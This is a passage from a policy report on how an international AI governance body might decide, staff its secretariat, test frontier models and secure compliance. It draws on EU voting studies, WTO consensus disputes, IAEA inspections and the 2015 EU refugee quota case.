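The depth of commitment, meaning how much a text requires states to do that they would not do anyway, fits the negotiation times better. Governments took longer to agree on texts that required more of them. The AI Act has 113 articles, backed by large fines. The convention's duties are general and mostly light. WAICO's founding agreement sets up an organisation, while the ASEAN guide and the UN resolution require almost nothing of governments.

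These are only five cases, though, and the starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Governments had already decided in September 2024 that the UN should have a panel and a dialogue, so it would be fair to count 11 months instead of seven. China may have drafted much of the WAICO agreement before it announced the plan.

WAICO's speed also owes a lot to political will. It had a powerful sponsor, and governments that disliked the idea could stay away instead of objecting. China also sponsored the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it proposed in October 2013. The founders signed the bank's charter in June 2015, almost 21 months later. Members had to commit capital, and this deeper commitment took nearly twice as long to agree as WAICO did. Neither case is strong evidence of how quickly all the leading AI powers could agree, since both left out governments that did not want to join.

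Political will matters even more once a text exists. The Council of Europe's AI convention places few demands on its parties, yet only the EU has ratified it. African governments brought their free trade agreement into force in 14 months because they expected to gain from it.

### Evidence from thousands of EU laws

The EU offers much better evidence on voting rules than five AI texts can. Its treaties require unanimity for some proposals and allow majority voting on others, and the same governments vote on both. Researchers have studied how long proposals take to pass using event history analysis, which estimates how likely a pending proposal is to pass on any given day. The method can include proposals still pending when a study ends. Leaving them out would make a slow voting rule look faster than it is, because the longest delays would be missing from the data.

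Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, applied this method to 5,183 Commission proposals for binding laws from 1984 to 1994. The median wait was 156 days, though one proposal on value-added tax took almost ten years. After allowing for the policy area, the type of law and the year, they estimated that proposals under unanimity took about 4.8 times as long as those under majority voting. In the raw figures, proposals that had already waited about 300 days had roughly the same chance of passing under either rule, which suggests that majority voting's advantage came early. Majority voting may settle ordinary disagreements quickly but help much less with the hardest ones.

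Schulz and König also found that giving the European Parliament a formal role made proposals take almost four times as long. The treaty reforms of 1987 and 1993 both extended majority voting and strengthened Parliament, so much of the gain in speed disappeared. On these estimates, a proposal that moved from unanimity without Parliament to majority voting with Parliament would take about 80% of its former time (3.9 / 4.8). This helps explain why the AI Act took three years despite majority voting. Citizens presumably get more of a say in return for the extra time.

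Golub, in *In the Shadow of the Vote* (1999), studied 1,141 proposals for directives, which are laws that set a goal and leave each country to write its own rules for reaching it. In 1974–79, majority voting cut the time to adoption by 74%, so unanimity took about 3.9 times as long, which is close to the other estimate. From 1979 the saving fell to 13%, which Golub blames on the arrival of Margaret Thatcher, whose fight over Britain's budget payments damaged relations in the Council.

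König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, replies that Golub's variable only marks the years after 1979, when many other things were happening, and that Britain's positions were often fairly moderate. König (2007) estimated governments' positions directly for almost 9,500 proposals and found that decisions took longer the further apart those positions were. So both researchers think disagreement slows decisions under any voting rule, though they dispute who caused it.

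Golub and König also disagree about which laws to count. Golub left out regulations, which apply directly in every country, because many of them are routine. König points out that from mid-1987 to late 1993 ministers had to discuss 362 contested regulations but only 129 contested directives. However, a larger share of directives was contested in those years, 27% against 16% of regulations. In the late 1990s regulations had the larger contested share, so neither sample is clearly the right one.

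The widest disagreement is about enlargement. Golub's first study found that the entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal did not affect how fast decisions were made. *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (Golub 2007) examined a larger set of directives and found that enlargement had made decisions faster. Robin Hertz and Dirk Leuffen (2011) covered all the directives, regulations and decisions that the Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006, and found that the EU legislated more slowly as it grew.

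These results may be compatible. Nugent (2016) argues in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making* that every enlargement after the first improved the EU's ability to decide by prompting members to change treaties and procedures. A larger group may well be slower under the same rules, but growth can also lead members to adopt better ones. An AI body that admitted many new members but kept its old rules would only become slower.

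In all of these studies, some of the delay may come from the subject rather than the voting rule, because the treaties reserve unanimity for subjects on which governments are especially wary of being outvoted. Controls for policy area remove part of this problem but probably not all of it. The effect may also have faded, since a Russian analysis of 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019 found that the voting rule had made no difference to speed since 2004. However, that analysis counted only directives that passed, so it does not show how many proposals failed under unanimity.

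The need for consensus can also lead governments to make concessions instead of delaying a decision. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) traces a 1975 proposal to cut tariffs on farm and fish products. Ireland was almost alone in opposing several of the cuts, and a Commission official wrote that the prospect of a vote had sped up the talks. But the governments eventually moved the proposal to a legal basis that required unanimity. They adopted it 63 days after the Commission had proposed it, with higher duties on mackerel and herring for Ireland than in the draft. Measuring only the time to adoption would show a quick decision but miss the concession to Ireland.

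### The World Trade Organization and one member's objection

At the WTO, a single government can block an agreement that the others have already finished. Under the WTO's founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, members are supposed to seek consensus and hold a vote if they cannot reach it, with one vote each. They voted by post on Ecuador's membership in 1995, but have worked almost entirely by consensus since then.

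An investment agreement at the WTO shows how requiring consensus can delay a deal. The agreement would make investment rules easier to find and permits simpler to obtain, without opening markets or giving investors new legal protection. Negotiators finished the text in July 2023, and 131 of the WTO's 166 members back it, including 94 developing economies. India alone blocked it at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, after South Africa and Türkiye withdrew their objections, according to SMN News' *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*.

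The supporters could not have called a vote, because an agreement among only some members (a "plurilateral" agreement) can be added to the WTO's rules "exclusively by consensus". Naidu (2026) explains that members need consensus to use this clause and every member's acceptance to amend it. The explanation comes from *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, a legal analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. Every member must also accept any amendment to the ordinary consensus rule, so any government that wants to keep its veto can block the change.

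India argues that admitting plurilateral agreements one by one would erode the WTO's founding principles, and that members should first agree on legal safeguards. In September 2026 it circulated principles for these safeguards but left the details to later talks (Trade β Blog, *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals*, 2026). Experts disagreed about whether India had softened its position or only wanted to appear more conciliatory.

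WTO members twice failed in 2025 to reach consensus on adding an agreement on electronic commerce to the organisation's rules, so 66 of them went ahead with interim arrangements among themselves. They still want to use WTO staff and facilities, and other members question whether they may. In October 2026, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the agreement's formal deposit, while the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

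Naidu sorts the 2026 reform proposals by what they would do to the consensus rule. The mildest would change only how members use the rule. The EU and others want governments to explain why when they block a decision, and Switzerland suggests that members promise not to block decisions that neither bind them nor affect their interests. Some proposals would count silence as consent after a deadline.

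Australia would go further and keep full consensus only for fundamental decisions. Procedural decisions could pass unless an important part of the membership kept opposing them. Australia also points out that the treaty already allows voting, so members could return to voting without an amendment. The African and Caribbean groups answer that consensus has become the working rule through 75 years of practice, going back to the WTO's predecessor.

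Other proposals would make it easier to add plurilateral agreements to the WTO. Argentina would admit any agreement that enough members supported, unless an objector could show in writing that it threatened a vital national interest. The United States suggests that such agreements operate outside the WTO for a fixed period before members decide whether to bring them in. Members could run an agreement outside the WTO without changing the treaty, but would have to change it to bring the agreement in over an objection.

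Most developing countries that have taken a position defend the consensus rule. According to *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, the African Group, the least-developed countries, India, Brazil and others argued at a meeting on 22 July 2026 that the WTO was paralysed by a long list of unkept promises, on farm subsidies and cotton among other things, and not by the voting rule. The report relies on unnamed diplomats and clearly favours these countries. They see consensus as a right they gained in exchange for concessions when the WTO began, and as the only thing that makes their single vote equal to anyone else's. The United States replied that members had fulfilled all the promises.

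This defence is strongest against rules on silence. Small delegations already struggle to follow every meeting, and Naidu warns that such rules would count their silence as consent. The defence is weaker against the investment agreement, which a large majority of developing members support. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as* (2026) notes that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements, although two-thirds of its members had joined the investment agreement. Consensus has also served the strongest member, the United States, which has used it for years to block appointments to the WTO's appeals body. As a result, that body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

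WTO members have discussed reform since 2022, with little progress. *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (Trade β Blog, 2026) quotes Norway's ambassador as saying in October 2026, "Are we stuck? Yes. Are we frustrated? Yes." The founders of an AI body would therefore do well to settle at the start which decisions can pass despite an objection.

### The pace of AI

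Between April and December 2026, the Council of Europe's convention gained one ratification, while AI models got better at breaking into computer networks. In April, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. That network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, a test that no AI could pass in spring was too easy to distinguish between the best models by winter.

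Critics of slow procedures conclude that consensus is unfit for AI, because governments will always be regulating the previous generation of models. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a safety threshold goes out of date every eight months, and governments start revising it only when that happens. If a revision takes d months, the threshold is out of date for a share of the time equal to

d / 8, if d is no more than 8.

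The Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act after three months of scrutiny, or six if Parliament or the Council asks for more time. A threshold revised this way would be out of date between 38% and 75% of the time, even if the Commission needed no time to prepare the change. If each revision required a full amendment that took eight months, as the one in 2026 did, the threshold would always be out of date. Tacit acceptance, which takes at least 18 months after the vote, would leave the threshold more than two revisions behind.

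But only parts of a treaty go out of date this quickly. A duty to test advanced models before release and to report serious accidents would make as much sense in December 2026 as in April, though the choice of test and the passing score would not. Governments could take two years to agree on the duty without much harm, provided they did not have to repeat the whole process for every new score. A slow international body also does less damage if its members are free to act alone in the meantime, as Vietnam did when it passed its own AI law.

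Deciding quickly also has a drawback, because governments know less when they act. If the EU had passed the AI Act within a year of the first draft, it would have finished in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and the law would have contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. The EU would then have needed to reopen a law that companies had just begun to follow. Even on its actual timetable, it had to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems.

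A simple comparison shows when a quick decision is worth the risk. Suppose a fast procedure brings a rule into effect T months sooner, and each month of a good rule prevents harm worth h. Haste also raises the chance of a mistaken rule by q, and a mistaken rule costs m a month for the R months it takes to correct. The fast procedure is better if

T × h > q × m × R.

Suppose acting early brings a rule into force 12 months sooner and prevents one unit of harm a month, but there is a 30% chance that the rule is a mistake that causes two units of harm a month. Acting early then prevents 12 units of harm, while the expected harm from a mistake is 0.6 units for each month it lasts. Acting early is therefore better if governments can correct a mistake within 20 months. If correction takes five years, the expected harm is 36 units and waiting would have been better. A body that needs consensus to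 repeal a rule is poorly suited to taking quick risks, because any member that benefits from a mistake can block its repeal. However, if waiting could allow catastrophic harm, acting early is worthwhile even when mistakes last for years.

### Speed without a new voting rule

Governments could keep both consensus and speed through the division of labour suggested earlier, in which they agree on the aim of a rule and technical staff choose and update the test. The danger is that a technical change can decide whether a company may sell its best product. Founders could limit this by letting staff move the passing score only within a set range and sending larger changes back to governments.

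Emergency powers go further and let a smaller group or a lower majority act for everyone when waiting would be dangerous. In July 2022, as Russia cut gas supplies, the Commission proposed that EU countries reduce their gas use by 15%. The Council adopted the regulation 16 days later by qualified majority, with Hungary and Poland against. It used a treaty article for economic emergencies that gives Parliament no vote. Nearly all governments have accepted a weaker power at the World Health Organization, whose director-general can declare an international health emergency and issue temporary recommendations. These do not bind states, and they lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them.

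For AI, the hard part would be deciding what counts as an emergency. A government with a leading developer will suspect that rivals want to use the emergency power to hold its companies back. The founding treaty could define the trigger in advance, such as a model passing an agreed hacking test without human help, so that members don't have to argue about the definition during a crisis. The draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier limits the risk of misuse by making emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless its Executive Council approves them.

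Such a time limit is a sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it. *The Constitution of Innovation*, a set of proposals for reforming the EU economy, would require these clauses throughout EU legislation. In the comparison above, a sunset clause caps R, so governments can justify acting on weaker evidence. The EU's gas regulation was due to expire after one year, and governments chose to extend it.

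The WTO has a similar device, the waiver, which releases members from a duty for a limited time. If members cannot agree on a waiver within 90 days, three-quarters of them can grant it, and they must review it annually if it lasts more than a year. Waivers can be much faster than amendments. In August 2003 members agreed by consensus to waive a patent rule so that poorer countries could import cheap generic medicines. They agreed to make the change permanent in 2005, but that amendment took effect only in January 2017.

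Sunset clauses work badly if renewal requires consensus, because one government can end a rule by refusing to extend it. The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all members renew them, and Hungary has repeatedly used the deadline to demand concessions. An AI safety threshold with the same clause would give every member a chance to bargain twice a year. Founders who want a threshold to last could let a majority renew it and require consensus only to make it permanent.

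## What an independent secretariat adds

Governments can revise AI rules faster if they let technical staff set the test and its passing score. This works only if the organisation has such staff and its members let them act. Most secretariats have much less power than that. The table lists the powers governments might give a secretariat, from weakest to strongest, using the safety threshold for advanced AI models as the example.

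| Power | A secretariat that has it | What it could do about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organise meetings | South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) | Book the room where governments argue about the score |
| Gather data | WTO | Collect and publish the results that developers report |
| Draft texts | Universal Postal Union (its budget) | Write the first version of the rule |
| Propose decisions | Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) | Put a new score to the members |
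| Inspect members | IAEA | Check the developers' models itself |
| Bring cases | Andean Community, in South America | Take a government that ignores the threshold to court |

A secretariat that can only draft writes what members have asked for, while one that can propose decides when to raise a question and what the first answer will be. A secretariat can have one of the two strongest powers without the other. For example, IAEA staff can inspect a nuclear site but cannot take the state to court. The European Commission is unusual in having nearly all six powers.

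### Delegation and pooling

States can create a strong secretariat without accepting majority voting. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes two ways that states transfer authority. They delegate it when they give it to an independent body, usually the secretariat, and they pool it among themselves when they join a body in which they can no longer block decisions alone.

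Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations from 0 to 1 on delegation and on pooling, based on each organisation's formal rules in 2010. For delegation, they checked nine powers, such as proposing policy, drafting the budget and acting against members that do not pay. For pooling, they looked at six kinds of decision and asked whether a majority could take them, whether they were binding and whether each state still had to ratify them. The correlation between the two scores was 0.02, so how much an organisation delegates does not help predict how much it pools.

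The International Maritime Organization ranked in the top tenth for pooling because its members decide most things by simple majority, but its 300 staff mainly support committees of governments. The Andean Community's secretariat, by contrast, drafts laws and can sue members, but the governments decide by consensus. ASEAN scored 0.28 on delegation and zero on pooling, as did NATO, and SAARC scored zero on both.

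States can freely combine delegating authority to staff with pooling it among themselves because each carries a different risk. Staff with authority may pursue their own agenda, whereas a state that pools authority may lose a vote. A government that keeps its veto can therefore let staff propose whatever they like, while one that accepts majority votes may feel safer if only governments, not staff, can make proposals.

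Hooghe and Marks found that organisations covering many subjects delegate more and pool less. A broad agenda creates more work for staff, but it also raises the chance that a vote will cause members political trouble at home. Organisations with more members delegate and pool more, and those with one dominant member delegate less. On these estimates, a worldwide AI body with a single narrow task would probably use majority voting quite widely. The strength of its staff is harder to predict, because a large membership favours delegation while a narrow task and a dominant member reduce it. These factors explain only about a quarter of the variation in delegation, compared with about two-thirds for pooling. The nine powers also don't include inspection, which an AI body might need most.

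### Four secretariats compared

The staff and budget figures below are approximate.

| Secretariat | Staff | Yearly budget | Who appoints the head | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Secretariat | Several hundred | $20 million | National leaders, rotating among countries in alphabetical order | Monitors how members carry out agreements and reports to the leaders |
| African Union Commission | Well over 1,000 | $600 million for the whole AU, much of it from outside donors | Heads of state and government, by a two-thirds vote | Proposes policies and drafts texts |
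| WTO Secretariat | 600–700 | 200 million Swiss francs | The Ministerial Conference, in practice by consensus | Monitors members' trade policies and publishes reports on them |
| IAEA Secretariat | 2,500 | Over €400 million | The Board of Governors, by a two-thirds vote, with the General Conference's approval | Inspects nuclear sites and reports breaches to the Board |

ASEAN's budget is small partly because all eleven members pay the same amount. Each member's share of the $20 million is less than $2 million, which is trivial for Singapore but less so for Laos, so the poorest members in effect limit what ASEAN can raise. An AI body that copied this rule could not afford a serious testing laboratory. The African Union has far more money, but donors who pay for particular programmes also influence which work gets done.

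Wolff (2022), a former deputy director-general of the WTO, writes in *WTO 2025* that it has the weakest staff of the main economic organisations. Its founding treaty required ministers to define the director-general's powers, but they never did. Staff write briefings and reports but make no concrete policy proposals. At the IMF, by contrast, the managing director chairs the executive board, sets its agenda, puts proposals to it and can break a tie. The OECD has far fewer members than the WTO but employs about 3,300 staff, and its secretary-general may submit proposals to the governments.

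Wolff attributes the difference to what each organisation does. The countries that supply the IMF's money want strong management to protect it. WTO members have agreed to limits on their own trade policy, and a weak secretariat leaves them more freedom. If this is right, governments might accept a powerful staff in an AI body that hands out computing power, but resist a powerful staff in a body that limits what their companies may release.

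Even a secretariat with few formal powers can sometimes break a deadlock. In 1991 Arthur Dunkel, who headed the WTO's predecessor, put forward a compromise draft that allowed a long round of trade talks to move towards agreement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WTO staff published data for governments to use on their own initiative. Wolff points out that the need for consensus gives an active director-general some protection, because it makes the role hard to restrict as well as hard to expand. But he warns that a director-general who goes too far without broad support could make members even less willing to change their positions.

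The IAEA combines delegation and pooling. Inspectors establish the facts, and the Board of Governors votes on what to do about them. After years of inspectors' reports on nuclear work that Iran had not declared, the board voted 27 to 3 in February 2006, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Neither the inspectors nor the board can punish a state, but Iran could not have blocked the referral by objecting.

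### What people inside these organisations think

In *Who performs better?* (2022), Diana Panke, Gurur Polat and Franziska Hohlstein tested whether features like these are associated with better results. They used a 2018–2019 survey of about 1,000 delegates to about 50 international organisations. The delegates, who represented governments and did not work for the secretariats, rated their own organisation's legitimacy and ability to solve problems on a scale of agreement.

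According to Forethought's summary, the survey that linked regional membership with better problem-solving also found that delegates rated problem-solving higher where the secretariat was autonomous and where diplomats argued over the merits of proposals. They rated it lower where decisions required consensus. Autonomous secretariats do not appear among the features associated with greater legitimacy, so delegates may find independent staff useful without thinking that this staff makes decisions more acceptable.

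This is weak evidence that autonomy improves results. Each delegate judged only one organisation, and someone used to slow trade talks may be pleased with progress that would disappoint a delegate to the OECD. The thousand answers cover only about 50 secretariats, which differ in many ways besides autonomy. Good results could also lead to autonomy, if governments give more freedom to staff who already work well or have an easy task. Only around a fifth of the delegates invited replied, and the most frustrated or most committed may have been more likely to reply.

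Ranjit Lall's *Beyond institutional design* (2017) has somewhat better evidence, because it draws on governments' official evaluations of international organisations as well as a survey of staff. Lall also finds that organisations perform better when their staff can make policy independently of states. But he argues that this independence depends on how technical the work is and whether staff have allies outside national governments, so founders cannot guarantee it by writing it into a treaty. Testing AI models is technical, which should help staff resist political pressure but could also make them dependent on the companies that understand the models best.

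### Who writes the AI science reports

Two international bodies already assess advanced AI, and both leave the conclusions to experts. The first report from one of them, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), lists 21 people who supported the Panel's 40 experts. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates the support team. Nine of the 21 are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. Only three helped with editing and drafting. These three belong administratively to the United Nations University but answer to the Panel on content.

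According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The experts described their first report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail. They wrote it in about three months, very little time for so few drafters, and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

The other body produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a secretariat of 14, nine from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a Montreal research institute. More than 30 people wrote the text. Over 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers, who could give only technical feedback. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed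 drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept, and Yoshua Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility. The procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) allow dissenting views to be recorded in the report if the experts cannot agree.

The two reports are less independent of each other than they seem. Bengio, who founded Mila, also co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. If both reports reach the same conclusion, governments should count that as somewhat less than two separate confirmations.

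Both bodies review research that others have published, much of it from the developers, and neither tests models itself. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Panel warns about companies assessing their own safety, yet relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. The Panel could only partly correct for this, because it has no laboratory for repeating the companies' tests.

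### What a testing secretariat would need

A secretariat that enforced a threshold would first need people who can test models, and AI companies pay such people far more than the UN does. It could borrow staff from national institutes such as Britain's, which have built their own test networks. This would be quick and fairly cheap, but borrowed staff may hesitate to fail a model from the country that still employs them. Drawing the team from several countries, and having nobody test models from their own, would reduce this problem.

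The testers would then need access to companies. The IAEA deals mainly with states, which Forethought lists among its weaknesses as a model for AI because private companies lead AI development. An AI treaty would therefore have to oblige each government to pass a law requiring its developers to let testers examine models before release and with safeguards switched off. Some in the industry may support this. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) says international AI institutions should monitor severe safety and security risks, though it is easier for a company to endorse monitoring than to open its own models to outsiders.

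States may also try to choose their inspectors. Under the usual IAEA agreements, a state can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced ones. An AI treaty could limit each government to a few refusals a year, enough to exclude a suspected spy but not an entire team.

Protecting secrets is the hardest part. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. A secretariat that stored weights from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. Test results are also dangerous if they describe exactly how a model broke into a network.

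The IAEA's stricter inspection agreements allow "managed access", in which a state can cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve. For AI, testers could work on the company's own computers, send the model any task they liked, and take away only the scores. But the company might then show them a safer model than the one it planned to sell. To guard against this, the testers could record a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. The company would need a new test after any significant change, which could be a considerable burden for firms that update their models every few weeks.

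### Losing control of the staff

A secretariat becomes harder for governments to supervise as it learns more that they don't know. *Delegation and Agency in International Organization* (2006) treats international organisations as bureaucracies that states can control to varying degrees. Staff can gain influence that nobody formally gave them, as happened at the WTO. Its dispute panels changed from case to case and the members of its appeals body worked part-time, while the staff who supported them stayed for years. According to Wolff, these staff became very influential over time, which critics of the system disliked.

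Founders can limit such influence with fixed terms. The IAEA normally limits its professional staff to seven years, though it then loses them when they are most experienced. Governments can also control staff through the budget, but only crudely. By 2022 the WTO's budget had not risen for more than ten years, and individual members had begun to use the budget committee to gain more control over the Secretariat's work. A better check on a testing body would be for a second laboratory to repeat any test that could block a release. The IAEA does something similar when it sends environmental samples to laboratories in several countries.

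The opposite danger is that staff serve their host or main funder. The British government commissioned the Safety Report and houses most of its secretariat. This arrangement may not have affected the text, since the writers controlled it, but a Chinese developer would have good reason to object if the same secretariat could block the developer's models.

Governments at the UN anticipated this problem. Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they were unwilling to leave the Panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technologies office and wanted to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with help from other agencies. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy aims. They also note that the Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan,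 Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of a technology fortune) but did not publish the amounts or conditions of the funding, or the interests of individual experts. They stress that this is not evidence of capture.

Other organisations handle such conflicts of interest more openly. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses them before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish detailed declarations, make experts withdraw from subjects where they have a conflict, and pool donations so that no government pays for a particular piece of work.

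Excluding everyone with links to industry would go too far, because companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models. By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 experts work mainly for large US technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. That limit seems reasonable for a body that writes reports. A stricter rule for a body that can stop a product from going on sale would let company experts explain a model to the testers but not help judge it.

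Compulsory contributions would protect a testing body better than donations, especially with a limit on the largest share. The UN caps any one country's share of its regular budget at 22%, which is what it charges the United States. Even so, late American payments have repeatedly left the UN short of cash. An AI secretariat could keep a year's spending in reserve, so a government angry about a test result could not close the laboratory by withholding its contribution.

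## Whether outvoted states comply or leave

A reserve fund could keep a testing laboratory open, but a government could still ignore results it disliked. Majority voting can settle the text of a rule, but it is worth having only if it also changes what the outvoted states do.

A state that does not want to follow majority decisions has three options. It can refuse to join, as the United States has done with the body that governs deep-sea mining. It can join, lose a vote and not comply, as Hungary did over asylum seekers. Or it can leave, as Japan did with the International Whaling Commission. In September 2018 the commission's members voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan gave notice that December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

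A member that ignores one decision usually still files reports, admits inspectors and follows the other rules, while a state that has left has no obligations to the other members. Founders may therefore prefer to tolerate some disobedience rather than push a member out.

### The EU's relocation vote of 2015

More than a million people reached Europe by sea in 2015, most of them landing in Greece and Italy. EU governments had agreed to take 40,000 asylum seekers from the two countries voluntarily. In September the Commission proposed moving another 120,000, with a compulsory quota for each state. Its original proposal would also have moved asylum seekers out of Hungary, whose government did not want the help.

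The Council of the EU adopted a plan for refugee quotas by qualified majority on 22 September 2015. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it and Finland abstained, according to the Council's minutes (2015). "We would have preferred consensus; we tried," said Jean Asselborn, the Luxembourg minister who put the plan to a vote, according to Agence Europe. Poland and the Baltic states had also criticised quotas, but only the four states that voted against the plan insisted on voluntary pledges to the end, according to OSW's *Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Romania, ‘no’ to allocating refugee quotas* (2015). Within minutes of the meeting, Slovakia's prime minister told members of parliament that he would reject the quotas, according to The Irish Times' *EU braces itself for backlash over migrant scheme*.

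The Czech government predicted in the minutes that the scheme would "never be functional". It argued that ministers should take such major decisions by consensus even where the treaty allows a vote, partly so that governments would carry them out. The figures in the table come from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, and combine both schemes up to the end of 2017.

| State | Position in September 2015 | Allocation | People taken | Share |
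|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Against | 4,180 | 728 | 17% |
| Slovakia | Against | 902 | 16 | 2% |
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 | 0% |
| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | 1,981 | 95% |
| Poland | For | 6,182 | 0 | 0% |
| Austria | For | 1,953 | 17 | 1% |
| Spain | For | 9,323 | 1,328 | 14% |
| Germany | For | 27,536 | 10,265 | 37% |

The four outvoted states took 8% of their combined allocation, and the other EU states in the scheme took 33%. But a government's vote was a poor guide to what it did later. Romania did better than Spain, and Finland, which had objected to binding quotas, took nearly everyone it was supposed to. Poland changed government a month after voting yes and took nobody. (Austria had permission to postpone part of its share.)

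Defiance also explains only part of the shortfall. If the four states had filled their quotas, the EU would still have relocated only about 39% of the number it had planned. The European Court of Auditors' *Migration management in Greece and Italy* (2019) attributes the shortfall mainly to the low number of eligible people whom the Greek and Italian authorities registered.

### Two court rulings and a fine

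Slovakia and Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision. The Court dismissed their case in September 2017, less than three weeks before the scheme expired. The Commission sued Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and won in April 2020. In *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020), the Court held that a state could not escape its quota by citing public order in general terms, or by deciding for itself that the scheme did not work.

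By then the scheme had been over for two and a half years, so the Court could only declare that the three states had broken the law. To obtain fines, the Commission would have had to bring a second case showing that they were still not complying, but there was no longer anything to comply with. The EU's court is unusually strong, but it ruled too late to enforce the quotas. An AI safety threshold that goes out of date within a year would create the same problem, unless a court could order a company to stop while the case was pending.

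Fines do not always work either. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a different ruling, on the right to apply for asylum. Hungary refused to pay, and that September the Commission began deducting the money from Hungary's EU funds, according to ABC News. If the daily penalty ran without a break, the total had reached about €1.1 billion by early December 2026. Zsiros (2026) reports that Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, wants a refund, arguing that other members now pursue similar border policies. At the start of December his government was hoping for a deal to end the fine, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

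### A weaker rule after the revolt

The EU has since made it easier to comply. Under a migration pact that has applied since June 2026, governments can take in asylum seekers, send staff and equipment, or pay €20,000 for each person they do not take, according to EUalive's *Six EU countries exempted from migrant relocation quotas under new solidarity pool* (2026). At that rate, Hungary could have paid about €26 million instead of taking in anyone under its 2015 quota. That is less than a month of its daily fine, so its objection was clearly not mainly about money.

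Hungary and Slovakia voted against the contributions for 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision on the establishment of the Annual Solidarity Pool* (2025), and pledged neither relocation places nor money. As of June 2026 the Commission had not penalised them. *How EU countries watered down 'solidarity' plans to relocate asylum seekers* (Genovese, 2026) describes how the other governments reduced their own obligations. The law sets a yearly minimum of 30,000 relocations and €600 million, but ministers cut this to 21,000 and €420 million because the pact would cover only about half of 2026. Excluding pledges from countries that will not have to deliver them, 8,878 places and €76 million remained. The EU now expects to relocate 1,283 people in 2026, according to Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026).

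On 3 December 2026 ministers returned to the full 30,000 for 2027, but fully exempted five countries and let Bulgaria take only ten people. Apart from Bulgaria, EUalive names only France, Germany and Romania as offering to take in asylum seekers, and Romania had voted no in 2015.

### Why governments follow most decisions they opposed

Most EU laws need less cooperation from outvoted governments than the relocation of asylum seekers does. Relocation requires an interior ministry to offer places, check applicants and house them, so the ministry can defeat the decision by doing nothing. By contrast, when ministers adopt a safety standard for lifts, manufacturers follow it so they can sell across the single market, and national judges apply it in disputes. A government that wanted to defy the standard would have to obstruct its own companies and courts.

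Voters also rarely care about technical rules such as lift standards. For years, the Commission's scoreboard has found governments late in writing only around 1% of single market directives into national law. This measures laws on paper and is weaker evidence about enforcement. *Complying with Europe* (2005), by Gerda Falkner and colleagues, followed six labour directives through the 15 countries that were then members. Some governments that had lost the argument in Brussels resisted afterwards, but administrative problems and unrelated domestic politics more often explained poor implementation.

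### The International Seabed Authority

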